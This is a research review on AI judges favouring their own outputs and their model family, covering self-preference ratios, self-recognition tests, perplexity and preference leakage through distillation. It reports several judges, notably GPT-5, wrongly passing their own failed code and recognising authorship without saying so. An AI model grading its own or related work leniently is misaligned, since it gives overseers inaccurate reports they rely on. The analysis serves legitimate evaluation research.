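The size of the lift also depended on which prompts and judges were included. It was 3.9 points on prompts from WildBench, a collection of real user requests, and 7.7 on the other prompts. Leaving out the Qwen judge reduced the average to 3.7, while leaving out any other judge raised it to between 7.1 and 9.1. Across 72 versions of the analysis, the average ranged from 3.9 to 23.1, so the direction of the effect is much better established than its size.

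It is also unclear whether every run measured family preference. *Who Judges Matters* states that no judge rated its own text, but doesn't specify which model wrote each family's answers. The larger model of each family judged the answers in the main experiment, and the smaller one judged the same answers in a rerun meant to check that compressing the models hadn't affected the result. The average lift in the rerun was 6.6 points. If either model wrote the answers, the run it judged measured self-preference.

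### Rubrics that a program can check

Code and compliance with formatting rules can be checked automatically, which shows whether a judge that favors its own family is wrong. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) tested 12 newer models from five families: Gemma 3, Llama 4, Qwen 3, Claude 4.5, and OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-oss-120B. Each model served as both candidate and judge. One benchmark, IFEval, has 541 prompts with instructions that a program can check, such as using no commas. The other, LiveCodeBench, consists of programming problems, and the judges had to say whether a program would pass each of 5,685 tests.

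A judge's error rate is the share of a candidate's failed requirements that the judge marks as met. The self ratio is the judge's error rate on its own outputs divided by its average error rate on unrelated models' outputs. The family ratio is the same calculation for outputs from other models in the judge's family. A ratio of 1 means no favouritism, so a judge that is equally lenient with all models also scores 1.

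The family ratios are supposed to exclude the judge's own outputs, but the published figures appear to include them. On LiveCodeBench, GPT-5 wrongly passed 38.0% of its own failed tests and 1.88% of those of unrelated models, a self ratio of about 20. In a separate comparison, Pombal and colleagues report that GPT-5 passed its own failures 5.49 times as often as those of GPT-oss-120B, its only sibling in the study. This implies a rate of 6.9% for the sibling, 3.7 times the rate for unrelated models. The published family ratio is 11.9, which matches the average of 38.0% and 6.9% divided by 1.88%. The error counts for GPT-oss-120B and for several judges on IFEval also fit only if the judge's own outputs are included.

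The table gives the published LiveCodeBench ratios, with the ratios for siblings alone in the last column. The sibling ratios are approximate, and those for the Gemma and Qwen families, which have three members each, depend on assuming the same error.

| Judge | Own outputs | Family, as published | Siblings only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.15 | 11.91 | 3.7 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 5.97 | 8.95 | 11.9 |
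| Qwen 3 4B | 2.21 | 1.41 | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.78 | 1.62 | 1.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.71 | 1.70 | 1.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 1.54 | 1.27 | 1.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.34 | 1.20 | 1.1 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1.17 | 1.20 | 1.2 |
| Qwen 3 30B | 1.08 | 1.15 | 1.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.03 | 1.04 | 1.0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.9 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 0.83 | 1.18 | 1.4 |

Most judges still passed their siblings' failures somewhat more often than those of unrelated models, and the difference was much larger for the two OpenAI models. But these ratios compare candidates within a judge's row, so they have the same weakness as the row comparison of Qwen and Yi. In this case, some models' mistakes are harder to spot than others'. GPT-5 failed only 337 of the 5,685 tests, mostly on programs that all the judges found hard to assess. GPT-oss-120B wrongly passed about 40% of GPT-5's failures, twice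 its rate for its own. A majority vote of five judges, only one of them from OpenAI, also wrongly passed GPT-5's failures 4.2 times as often as those of unrelated models. Some of GPT-oss-120B's ratio of 11.9 must therefore come from GPT-5's mistakes being harder to spot.

To address this problem, Pombal and colleagues sorted the programs into four difficulty bands by how accurately the 12 judges had assessed them. GPT-5's self ratio was still between 7 and 15 in three of the bands, but in the easiest band GPT-5 passed none of its own failed programs. GPT-oss-120B's self ratio fell to 1.1 in the hardest band. The researchers applied this control only to self-preference, so it is unknown how much of the sibling effect would remain with the same control.

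On IFEval, all the published family ratios were above 1, but most were below 1.2 and some were based on few cases. The highest, 1.50 for GPT-oss-120B, was based partly on 32 requirements that GPT-5 failed. GPT-5's ratio for its sibling alone was about 0.85, and a ratio below 1 is the opposite of favouritism.

Extra reasoning didn't remove the bias on IFEval. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 reasoned at high effort rather than the default, its accuracy rose from 84% to 92%, but its self ratio also rose, from 0.98 to 1.63. A larger share of its remaining mistakes were in its own favour.

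### The column comparison on medical answers

HealthBench, the third benchmark, has 5,000 medical conversations and more than 48,000 criteria written by people. Many of the criteria require judgment, such as whether an answer communicates well, and no program can check them. Pombal and colleagues used the majority vote of five judges as the reference, each the largest or nearly the largest model in its family. For each candidate, they calculated how far each judge's total score (out of 100) was above or below the reference, then subtracted the judge's general leniency.

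Gemma 3 4B overrated its own outputs by 10.9 points. Gemma 3 12B overrated them by 3.1 points and Gemma 3 27B by 4.4, which the researchers describe as a family effect. But four judges from other families overrated them by similar amounts, which is evidence against that interpretation. Llama 4 Scout overrated them by 3.2 points, Llama 4 Maverick by 3.3, Qwen 3 4B by 4.1 and Qwen 3 30B by 4.9. The other five unrelated judges slightly underrated them.

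The published grid has enough detail to make the same comparison for all 12 candidates, setting the average score from siblings against the average from unrelated judges. This also removes any bias in the reference vote, since the reference for a given candidate is the same whichever judge is marking. The average lifts by family are:

| Family | Average lift from siblings (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
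| Gemma | +3.4 |
| OpenAI | +1.7 |
| Claude | +0.4 |
| Qwen | −0.2 |
| Llama | −1.6 |

The average lift across all 12 candidates is +0.9 points, but it falls to about zero without the scores from one judge, Gemma 3 4B. It was the least accurate of the 12 and overrated the two larger models in its family by 8.5 and 5.8 points.

The OpenAI figure is doubtful as well. GPT-oss-120B marked GPT-5 down by 2.0 points. This counts as a positive lift only because several weaker judges marked GPT-5 down much further, by up to 12.5 points, perhaps because they couldn't tell the best answers from ordinary ones. The two Claude judges rated GPT-5 above the reference. GPT-5 marked itself up by 4.6 points, so on this benchmark it clearly favoured itself, but GPT-oss-120B did not favour it.

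The earlier study may have found clear lifts where HealthBench shows almost none because the two used different formats. Pombal and colleagues compared formats on IFEval and found much stronger self-preference when judges chose between two answers than when they checked requirements or gave scores. If family preference behaves the same way, the 6.7-point lift applies to head-to-head comparisons and is weak evidence about rubrics. The two studies also tested different models, with no generation of any family in common.

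### Families by ancestry

Both studies define a family by its developer's product line. Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026), in *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, also looked at models from different companies that share components. They had 12 models that can process images write one-sentence captions for 4,500 photographs and then score all the captions, both with and without human-written captions as a guide, for a total of about 1.3 million scores. They adjusted the scores for each judge's strictness and then for each candidate's average, so the results show which judges were unusually generous to a given candidate. This method is close to the column comparison.

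All 12 models favoured their own captions. Four of them were built on Alibaba's Qwen language models, though not all by Alibaba (Molmo, for instance, comes from the Allen Institute for AI). Of the 12 scores these four models gave one another, nine were higher than the rated model's average. That was the second-highest count among the 495 possible groups of four models. This suggests a preference for models of the same family, but a fair coin would also give nine or more heads in 12 tosses about 7% of the time.

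LLaVA-1.5, an open model for describing images, favoured two of its successors by 1.4 and 1.3 standard deviations. Koyama and colleagues point out that the successors inherited parts of its training process. One reused some of the training data and the component that links images to the language model. The figures measure how unusual a judge's bonus was rather than how many marks it added, so if 12 judges nearly agree about a candidate, a very small bonus can exceed one standard deviation.

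The same study found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek strongly favoured each other's outputs. The researchers couldn't identify the cause because GPT-4o's training data is secret. A leaderboard that only barred judges from rating their own company's models would still let such a pair rate each other.

Models from one family can also differ in character, meaning the dispositions and values they get from training. In *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?*, Garg (November 2026) asked models with different trained characters to score the same stories. The judge's character changed the scores, but judges favoured stories by models that shared their character or family "only slightly". This suggests that in creative writing a shared family may matter less than how an individual judge was trained.

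### Size, reach and age of the evidence

Family preference varies too much between studies for any single figure to describe it. Llama judges showed no preference in Spiliopoulou and colleagues' study, favored their family by 3.4 points in *Who Judges Matters*, and disfavored it on HealthBench. Qwen judges favored their family by 7.6 points in head-to-head comparisons but showed no preference on HealthBench's medical criteria. OpenAI's models come closest to a consistent pattern. They favored their family in two studies, one that compared their ratings with human scores and one on code, but each study included only about two OpenAI models, and neither checked how judges from other families rated the same candidates.

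The average lift of 6.7 points in head-to-head contests would matter on a leaderboard. It is larger than eight of the nine gaps between neighbours in the top ten of AlpacaEval 2.0, which is based on pairwise comparisons, although a win rate there isn't quite the same quantity as support. When judges score with rubrics, the typical effect looks closer to a point or less, and people who run leaderboards could reasonably worry more about judges that grade their own outputs.

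The evidence is also becoming outdated. *Who Judges Matters* tested four model families from 2024, and most of the models in *Play Favorites* are from the same year. Pombal and colleagues tested models from 2025. The study of clinical questions used newer models. Its published figure for family preference can't isolate the effect of siblings, but its data might. Ansari and colleagues could compare the rank a model received from its sibling with the rank it received from the six unrelated judges.

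## Whether judges recognise their own output

A judge might favour its own outputs because it recognises them. Self-recognition is a model's ability to tell its own text from text by people or other models. It doesn't require self-awareness. If a model used more semicolons than people or other models, picking the text with the most semicolons would count as self-recognition.

Researchers use two tests to check whether a model recognises its own output. In the pair test, the model sees one text of its own and one by another author, and picks the one it wrote. Guessing gives a score of 50%. In the single-text test, the model sees one text and says whether it wrote it. This is harder because the model has nothing to compare the text with. The scores are also harder to interpret, because if only one text in ten is the model's own, answering "no" every time gives 90% accuracy.

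### The first experiments

*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* introduced the hypothesis that recognition causes self-preference. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 7B summarised 1,000 XSUM news articles in one sentence each and 1,000 CNN/DailyMail articles in three or four short lines each. The researchers then showed each model one of its own summaries beside one by another model or a person. They asked in one prompt which summary the model had written, and in another which it preferred. The score is the probability the model gave to its own summary, averaged over both orders of presentation, so 0.5 is chance.

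GPT-4 recognised its own summaries fairly well, while the other two models stayed close to chance. The models found it easiest to distinguish their own summaries from human-written ones, and Llama 2 couldn't distinguish its own from those of the GPT models at all. When shown one summary at a time, only GPT-4 did noticeably better than guessing, and it rarely labelled a summary as its own, even when it had written it.

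The researchers then trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to pick out their own summaries, using 500 articles from one collection, and tested them on both. GPT-3.5 improved greatly. According to the paper's introduction, both models passed 90%, but in the detailed results Llama 2 scored between 0.45 and 0.79. The table gives the untrained scores and some of GPT-3.5's scores after training.

| Model | Recognition, XSUM | Preference, XSUM | Recognition, CNN | Preference, CNN |
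|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.91 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| GPT-3.5 trained to recognise itself on XSUM | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| GPT-3.5 trained to recognise itself on CNN | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| GPT-3.5 trained to pick the longer CNN summary | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| GPT-3.5 trained to pick the CNN summary with more vowels | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.18 | 0.17 |

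Across the trained versions, recognition and preference rose and fell together in a nearly linear relationship. The researchers added the controls in the last two rows to check that the link didn't come from training in general. The controls fit the same line, which the researchers counted in favour of their hypothesis.

Training a model on one question about a pair of summaries may simply make it answer other such questions in the same way. The controls don't rule this out as an explanation for the linear relationship between self-recognition and self-preference. The version trained to pick the longer CNN summary gave its own summaries 0.17 when asked which it had written and 0.19 when asked which it preferred. If GPT-3.5's summaries were usually the shorter ones, a model that kept picking the longer summary regardless of the question would produce these numbers. The two prompts are also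 similar, and both ask for a 1 or a 2.

Untrained models don't have this problem. Within single pairs of summaries, the more confident the untrained GPT-3.5 was that it had written a summary, the more it tended to prefer it, with a correlation of about 0.4 on a scale from −1 to 1. But the model may prefer summaries because it recognises them as its own, or it may claim summaries as its own because it thinks they are good. To exclude the second possibility, the researchers showed that judges didn't prefer the trained models' summaries to those of the original models. This rules out that training improved the models' writing, but not that a model claims whatever it considers well written. The researchers called their results initial evidence and said that proof would need tools, which didn't yet exist, for examining the inside of a model.

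### Conflicting results on newer models

*Know Thyself?* (Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) found almost no self-recognition. Ten models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, each wrote 100 texts of about 100 words and 100 of about 500 words. Each model then classified every text as its own or not. In a separate test, it picked the author of each text from a list of all ten models.

When asked whether they had written a text, the models had an average accuracy of 82% for short texts and 72% for long ones, lower than the 90% they would have got by always answering "no". GPT-5 almost never answered "yes", while GLM-4.5 did so for nearly half of the texts. When asked to pick the author from a list, the models were right 10% to 11% of the time, about as often as if they had guessed. For the long texts, 98% of their answers named a GPT or Claude model, though those models had written only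 40% of the texts.

An accuracy below 90% doesn't prove that a model can't recognise its own writing. A model that labelled 50% of its own texts and 25% of other models' texts as its own would have some ability to tell them apart, but it would be right only 72.5% of the time because nine in ten texts are by other models. The list of model names poses a different problem, because models can't always identify their own names. GPT-5 once rejected "gpt-5" as fake because it had no record of such a model being released. Still, nine of the ten models could reliably name their own family, which should have helped them more than it did.

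St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Generated Text Recognition*, ran both tests on the same 21 models and found that much of the disagreement between earlier studies came from their use of different tests. They used four kinds of text: summaries, conversation, answers to safety questions, and code. In the pair test, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were right about 80% of the time or more on every kind of text. In the single-text test, most models scored closer to chance.

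The gap between the tests matters for judging because a judge making a pairwise comparison sees both answers, as it does in the pair test. Pombal and colleagues found much stronger self-preference in pairwise comparisons than in rubrics or scores, and suggest that seeing both answers makes it easier for a judge to identify its own.

### Claiming the better text

Some of this apparent recognition is a judgment of quality. In 2024 Davidson and colleagues found that models asked to pick out their own answer chose the one they thought best, according to a summary in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026). St. Amand and colleagues checked this by asking models about the same pairs of texts twice, once about authorship and once about quality. How often a model preferred its own text accounted for 61% to 89% of the variation in how often the model recognised that text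 as its own, depending on the kind of text.

A model that claims the better text as its own will look good at recognition when its rivals are weak and bad when they are strong. The researchers measured strength by Elo score on Arena, a leaderboard based on people's votes. In the pair test, the fitted accuracy was about 60% against an equally strong rival, and it fell by 15 percentage points for every 100 Elo points added to the rival's score. A model should therefore be right about 75% of the time against a rival 100 Elo points weaker, but only 45% against one 100 points stronger, because it credits itself with the stronger model's work.

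The 60% accuracy against equally strong rivals suggests that quality isn't the whole explanation. Fitted accuracy at equal strength was clearly above chance for 17 of 23 model configurations. It was 78% for Qwen 3 80B, 75% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 72% for Claude Opus 4.1, but only 53% for GPT-4.1. In the single-text test, average accuracy was 54%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell to 51%.

But even these figures could come from self-preference. Arena scores reflect what people prefer, and a judge may rate its own style higher than people do. If such a judge labels whichever text it rates higher as its own, it will pick its own text more than half the time against a model with the same Arena score, even without recognising it. Self-preference would then produce the apparent recognition, the reverse of the original hypothesis.

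Judges may also recognise their own text from simple cues such as length. St. Amand and colleagues didn't control for length, and they cite earlier work by Ackerman and Panickssery in which Llama 3 8B was worse at recognising its own text when the texts were of similar length. *From Implicit to Explicit* (2025) describes how the same two researchers could make that model claim or deny writing a text by adjusting a pattern in its internal activity. So the model carries some internal signal about authorship, but changing its claims doesn't necessarily change its ratings.

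### Training judges to recognise themselves

A better test of cause is to change a judge's self-recognition and then give it an ordinary rating task. St. Amand and colleagues trained three models to claim their own texts, then had them rank answers to the 805 instructions of AlpacaEval 2.0. After training on pairs from conversations, GPT-OSS 20B ranked its own answers 0.76 places higher on average, and Qwen 3 30B ranked its own 0.45 places higher. Llama 3.1 8B ranked its own answers lower after five of seven kinds of training. Ranking many answers differs greatly from choosing between a 1 and a 2, so the habit that may explain the earlier straight line is less likely to explain these gains.

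The researchers also trained judges to identify another model's text as their own. GPT-OSS 20B, trained to do this with Qwen 3 30B's text, ranked Qwen's answers 1.14 places higher. Qwen, trained to do the same with text by the larger GPT-OSS 120B, ranked that model's answers 0.33 places higher. Greater sensitivity to style would not by itself explain why the judges favoured the models whose text they had learned to identify as their own.

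This experiment is the best evidence that recognition can cause preference, but the training rewarded the judge for choosing text in a certain style. The judge may have learned to choose that style whether or not it took the text to be its own. One way to test this would be to train a judge to identify Qwen's text as Qwen's. If it then favoured Qwen just as much, the claim of authorship would be irrelevant. The effect may also be smaller in judges that haven't been trained this way.

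In their study of checkable rubrics, Pombal and colleagues found a similar link in untrained judges. They asked each of nine open-weight judges whether it had written a given output, then computed self-preference separately for the outputs the judges correctly identified as their own and those they didn't. A ratio of 1 again means no favouritism.

| Benchmark | Own outputs the judge claimed | Own outputs the judge didn't claim |
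|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench (code) | 1.88 | 0.72 |
| IFEval (formatting rules) | 1.16 | 1.09 |
| HealthBench (medical answers) | 1.01 | 0.78 |

The difference was striking on code, where judges were lenient with failed programs they claimed to have written and slightly harsh with those they didn't claim. The researchers took this as support for the recognition hypothesis. But the same pattern would appear if judges claimed whatever programs they thought were good, since they would both claim and pass a faulty program that looked correct to them. A natural check is to look at failed programs by other models that the judges wrongly claimed. If the judges were just as lenient with those, their leniency would depend more on believing they wrote a program, or merely thinking it was good, than on having written it.

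### Recognising a sibling

For recognition to explain family preference as well as self-preference, a judge must treat a sibling model's text as its own, or at least as related. Researchers have barely tested this. St. Amand and colleagues list family-level recognition among the questions they didn't explore. In a small preliminary experiment, Bai and colleagues asked which model family had written a text instead of which exact model, and saw no improvement.

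*Agent-to-Agent Theory of Mind* (Choi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing this. The researchers had models from several families read mathematical solutions, code, summaries and other responses, and pick from a list the model family that wrote each one. Models did best on their own family, many with over 90% accuracy, and the researchers concluded that models reliably identify responses from their own family.

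That conclusion seems too strong. A model that answered with its own family's name every time would be right about all of its family's texts. The researchers therefore also used the F1 score, which penalises false claims by combining the share of a family's texts that a model finds with the share of its claims that are correct. On mathematics, the GPT models scored 0.37 for their own family. Two of the nine models in the study were GPT models. If each supplied equally many texts, answering "GPT" every time would find all the GPT texts and be right 2/9 of the time, which gives

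F1 = 2 × 1 × 0.22 / (1 + 0.22) = 0.36.

The main results also average over whole families, so they don't separate a model's recognition of its sibling from its recognition of itself.

A proper test would compare how often a judge labels text from another model in its family as its own with how often it does so for equally good text from an unrelated model. The data published by St. Amand and colleagues should allow a first attempt, because they include three sizes of Llama 3.1 and four Claude models. Until someone runs this test, the idea that recognition explains family preference is only a guess.

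### Reading a label

A judge can also learn from a label who wrote a text, without recognising the style. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* labelled each summary with its author and then swapped the labels. On XSUM, GPT-4's score for its own summaries fell from 0.73 with correct labels to 0.32 with swapped ones, so it then preferred the summaries labelled as its own. On the longer CNN summaries, its score fell only from 0.94 to 0.89. Llama 2 ignored the labels on both datasets.

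Naming the author of each answer seems to have little effect on newer judges. Ansari and colleagues repeated their clinical rankings on 200 of the 620 questions with every author named. On those questions, judges had ranked their own answers 1.24 places higher than outside judges did when the names were hidden. With the names shown, the advantage was 1.15, so hiding the names had not reduced the bias. The drop of 0.094 places, about 8%, is small but statistically significant. Gemini 3.1 Pro's advantage fell most, from 0.78 to 0.54, while GPT-5.6 Sol's barely changed, from 2.98 to 2.90.

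The researchers take this as a sign that judges respond to style, formatting or ways of reasoning rather than to identity. But the judges may have already recognised their own answers, in which case the names would have added no information. Or a judge may not have identified which label referred to itself, as happened with GPT-5 in the study by Bai and colleagues. Models may also adjust their ratings to appear more impartial when they can see that they are grading themselves.

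In a small 2026 experiment, three open-weight models reviewed 63 pieces of Python code, each in a correct and a faulty version, and decided whether to accept the code or test it first. The experiment isolated the effect of the label by changing only the name of the model that had supposedly submitted the code. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B became more cautious whatever the name, but least so for OpenAI's own models and most for Google's Gemma. When the code carried a Gemma name, GPT-OSS switched from accepting to testing in 34 of 126 decisions. Qwen 3.6 27B was instead less favourable to its own family. With English instructions, its probability of accepting code was 5.6 percentage points lower under Qwen names than under the names of other models familiar to it, and it was most favourable to Claude.

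These preferences changed with the language of the instructions. In English, Qwen was less willing to accept code labelled as its own family's and more willing to accept code labelled with an invented model name. In Polish, the first effect disappeared and the second reversed. The experiment was small and ran the models without step-by-step reasoning, but it shows that a family name on a piece of work can raise or lower its chance of being accepted.

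### Neither necessary nor sufficient

Judges don't appear to need to be able to say that a text is their own in order to favour it. GPT-5 almost never identified its own texts in the tests by Bai and colleagues, yet it showed by far the highest self-preference on code in the study by Pombal and colleagues. The tasks differed, so the comparison is loose. In the clinical study, all eight judges favoured their own answers even though their prompt included an instruction not to work out which model had written an answer.

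A judge may recognise a text as its own without saying so. GPT-5 wrote in its reasoning that claiming authorship without certainty "isn't a good idea", which is caution rather than ignorance. Such unstated recognition is hard to distinguish from a preference for familiar text, which requires no notion of authorship.

A judge that recognises its own output does not necessarily favour it. After Llama 3.1 8B learned to recognise its own text, it mostly ranked that text lower than before. Telling judges who wrote each text slightly reduced self-preference in the clinical study. Qwen judged code more harshly when it was labelled as the work of a Qwen model.

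The evidence supports the view that recognition can strengthen the bias in some judges, especially after training that links a style to the judge itself, but how much it contributes in ordinary judges is still unknown. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* proposed testing this more directly by rewording a text until the judge no longer recognises it, then checking whether the preference disappears too.

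## Familiar text, shared training and shared opinions

A judge can favour a related model's text without recognising it. The text may be easy for the judge to predict. The two models may also have learned the same habits from the same data, or they may share beliefs, including false ones. These explanations overlap, since shared training can produce both familiar text and shared beliefs.

### Familiar text

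A language model writes by giving a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next, then choosing among the likely ones. Researchers can also run a model over a finished text and record how probable it found each token. Suppose a text has three tokens, and a judge gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. The natural logarithms are −0.69, −1.39 and −2.08, which average −1.39. This mean log-probability is a common measure of judge-side likelihood, and perplexity expresses the same thing as a positive number:

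perplexity = e^(−mean log-probability) = e^1.39 ≈ 4

Lower perplexity means that the text is more familiar to the judge. A perplexity of 4 means that the judge's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among four equally likely tokens. If the judge had given every token in the text a probability of 0.5, the perplexity would be 2.

Since models mostly write tokens to which they assign high probability, their own text tends to have low perplexity for them. In *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024) proposed that this low perplexity explains self-preference. They used conversations in which people had voted for one of two models' answers, and had eight of those models judge the same pairs. GPT-4 agreed with the human vote 94.5% of the time when people preferred its own answer, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other model's.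 This gap of 52 percentage points was the largest among the eight models.

Noise in the votes could produce a difference like that without any bias. GPT-4's answers won 88% of these comparisons. Suppose they were really better in 95%, and people voted for the wrong answer 8% of the time. Most votes against GPT-4 would then be mistakes. A perfect judge would agree with only 38% of the votes against GPT-4 and nearly all the votes for it, a difference of about 0.62.

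The test of familiarity doesn't depend on that number. Wataoka and colleagues sorted the pairs by how much the two answers differed in perplexity, and compared the judges' choices with people's. Four of six open models favoured the low-perplexity answer more strongly than people did. For these four, the preference changed little when the judge had written one of the answers, as one would expect if it came from familiarity rather than authorship. Several Llama 2 and Llama 3 models also favoured low-perplexity answers more than people did.

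But the researchers couldn't obtain perplexities for GPT-4, the judge with the clearest self-preference. Favouring predictable answers also didn't always lead to self-preference. One of the four models, oasst-pythia-12b, predicted its own answers better than other models' answers and favoured predictable answers more than people did, yet it slightly underrated its own.

### From familiar text to family preference

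Models in one family learn from similar data, so each should be able to predict the others' text fairly well. *Who Judges Matters* tested this by measuring the probability each judge assigned to the first 400 characters of every answer. The mean log-probability was −0.69 for answers from the judge's own family and −1.38 for the rest. These correspond to perplexities of about 2 and 4, so judges gave their own family's text about twice the probability per token. Every family's answers enter both averages, once with the related judge and three times with unrelated ones, so the gap can't come from some families writing more predictable text in general.

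When the researchers then added likelihood to their statistical model of the verdicts, the effect of a shared family fell from 0.299 to 0.116. In an otherwise even contest, this is a drop in win rate from 57% to 53%. The remaining effect was statistically significant.

As the study itself cautions, this 61% drop does not establish how much of the family preference familiarity causes. In this kind of statistical model, a coefficient can change when researchers add another variable, even if that variable isn't part of the cause. A more serious problem is that something else might produce both the familiarity and the favour. For example, two Qwen models might both have learned in training to open their answers with a short summary. The Qwen judge would find such a summary easy to predict, and might also reward it because it learned in training to treat summaries as a mark of a good answer. Predictability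 would then have no influence on the verdict, but adding it to the statistical model would still shrink the family effect, because it would identify the answers with summaries. The 61% could also be too low, because the first 400 characters cover only the start of an answer and a fuller measure of likelihood might account for more of the effect.

Pombal and colleagues found evidence that familiarity is not the main cause of self-preference, though their evidence does not concern family preference. For nine open-weight judges, they sorted outputs into quarters by perplexity, then divided a judge's leniency towards its own failures by its leniency towards other models' failures in the same quarter. If familiarity fully explained self-preference, this ratio would be 1. In the most familiar quarter it was 1.48 on code (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.61), 1.03 on medical answers and 0.94 on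 formatting rules. The other quarters held too few of the judges' own outputs to be informative, and in one of them the interval ran from 0 to 44.

So the case against familiarity depends on the results for code, and even there the control is rough. Each band contains a quarter of all outputs, so a judge's own outputs may still be the most familiar ones within it. Familiarity could therefore still account for part of the 1.48.

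Pombal and colleagues concluded that self-preference is tied more closely to recognition and length than to perplexity. On code, the ratio was 0.90 for the shortest quarter of a judge's outputs and 5.32 for the longest. But the length analysis also included GPT-5, whose overall ratio on code was about 20, and the two Claude models, so its figures aren't comparable with those for perplexity. The researchers also suggest that longer outputs may just be harder to evaluate.

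Familiarity also modestly predicts verdicts in other settings. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) examined judges comparing answers in English and Chinese. The correlation between perplexity and preference was only about −0.3 to −0.4, so perplexity accounted for 9% to 16% of the variation. At a given difference in perplexity, a judge was more likely to choose an English answer over a Chinese one than over another English one.

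Models also share some preferences about text. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalysed an experiment by Laurito and colleagues in which five models chose between descriptions written by people and by models. All five chose GPT-4's product descriptions over human ones at least 77% of the time, while people did so 36% of the time. Beyond this shared preference, models favoured their own text by only 1.9 percentage points (confidence interval −0.8 to 4.6). GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 showed no sign of favouring each other, but one pair of related models is not enough to settle whether models favour their own family. Comparing model judges only with people, as Wataoka and colleagues did, can make a shared preference look like self-preference.

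### Shared training

The evidence for shared training is stronger, because it comes from experiments that changed what the candidates learned. *Preference Leakage* distinguishes three relationships between the judge and the model that writes a candidate's training data: they can be the same model, one can descend from the other through further training or training on its outputs, or they can be different models in the same product family.

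In the main experiment, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts. The researchers trained separate copies of two smaller models, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 14B, on each set of answers. They started from versions without instruction training, because that training might already have included text from other models. The three large models then judged these "students" in pairs, comparing their answers to two standard sets of questions.

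The preference leakage score compares a student's win rate when its own teacher judges with the average of its win rates under its own teacher and the rival's teacher. Suppose GPT-4o's student beats Gemini's in 60% of comparisons when GPT-4o judges and in 40% when Gemini judges. The average is 50%, and the win rate from GPT-4o is 20% above it. Gemini's student also gets a win rate 20% above its average when Gemini judges, so the score is 20%. The score equals the gap between the two judges in percentage points when the students are evenly matched, but the same gap gives a higher score when one student is much stronger.

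| Teachers, also acting as judges | Mistral students | Qwen students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |

All the large scores involve Gemini. Ties aside, the two students' win rates add up to 100%, so each score measures how much two judges disagree and can't show which of them is biased. Gemini may have overrated its own students, or the other two judges may have underrated them. GPT-4o and Llama barely disagreed, even though each was comparing its own student with the other's. A judge therefore isn't necessarily biased toward its own student, at least when the rival student's teacher has similar preferences.

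The effect also appeared when a model learned from the teacher indirectly. The researchers had a student answer new prompts and trained a fresh copy of Mistral on those answers, so the new model never saw the original teacher's text. The score was 22.3%, almost as high as the 23.6% for students that learned from the teacher directly.

The bias seems to depend a good deal on what the student copies from the teacher. When students learned only from the teacher's choices between pairs of answers, instead of imitating its text, the score fell from 23.6% to 5.2%. When an untrained student only saw four of the teacher's answers in its prompt, the score was −2.7%. Mixing in text from people or other models reduced the effect roughly in proportion, with no threshold below which it disappeared. The bias was smallest on questions with definite answers, such as mathematics, and larger on writing and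 programming.

The judges generally couldn't identify their students' answers. When asked to, they were right between 30% and 53% of the time, while a small classifier trained to do this sorted answers by teacher with 82% accuracy. The students had clearly picked up recognisable traits from their teachers, and these could affect a judge's verdict. This is the best evidence that a judge can favour a related model's answer without identifying its source.

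The same could happen when one company distils a model from another company's outputs and sells it under its own name. A rule that only stopped judges from rating their own brand's models wouldn't prevent this. The result with the intermediary suggests that it could happen even if the seller never used the judge's outputs directly. The effect should be weaker for a commercial model that learned from many sources than for a student that learned from only one.

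Evidence from actual leaderboards is limited. AlpacaEval 2.0, with a version of GPT-4 as judge, ranked three Vicuna models an average of 1.33 places higher than a leaderboard based on people's votes did. Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT conversations, so a bias toward related models would favor it, but a difference of about one place among three models could have many causes.

Developers can avoid the most direct kind of leakage by using one judge to produce training data and an unrelated one to evaluate the result. *Mitigating Preference Leakage via Strict Estimator Separation for Normative Generative Ranking* (2026) does this, but acknowledges that its term "leakage-free" doesn't cover what the models learned in pre-training. If both judges learned from much of the same web text, they may still share some preferences.

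### Shared opinions and mistakes

A judge model without an answer key has to rely on its own judgment of what is correct, so it may accept a wrong answer that it would have given itself. If other models in its family make the same mistakes, it scores them too high, even without any preference for their text.

Suppose a judge model grades answers to 100 questions by checking whether they match its own, 80 of which are right. A model from the judge's family answers 60 questions correctly, all of them among the judge's 80, and repeats 15 of the judge's 20 mistakes, so it scores 75. An unrelated model also answers 60 correctly, but only 52 of these are among the judge's 80, and it repeats 3 of the judge's mistakes, so it scores 55. The two models are equally accurate, and the 20-point gap comes entirely from the opinions they share with the judge.

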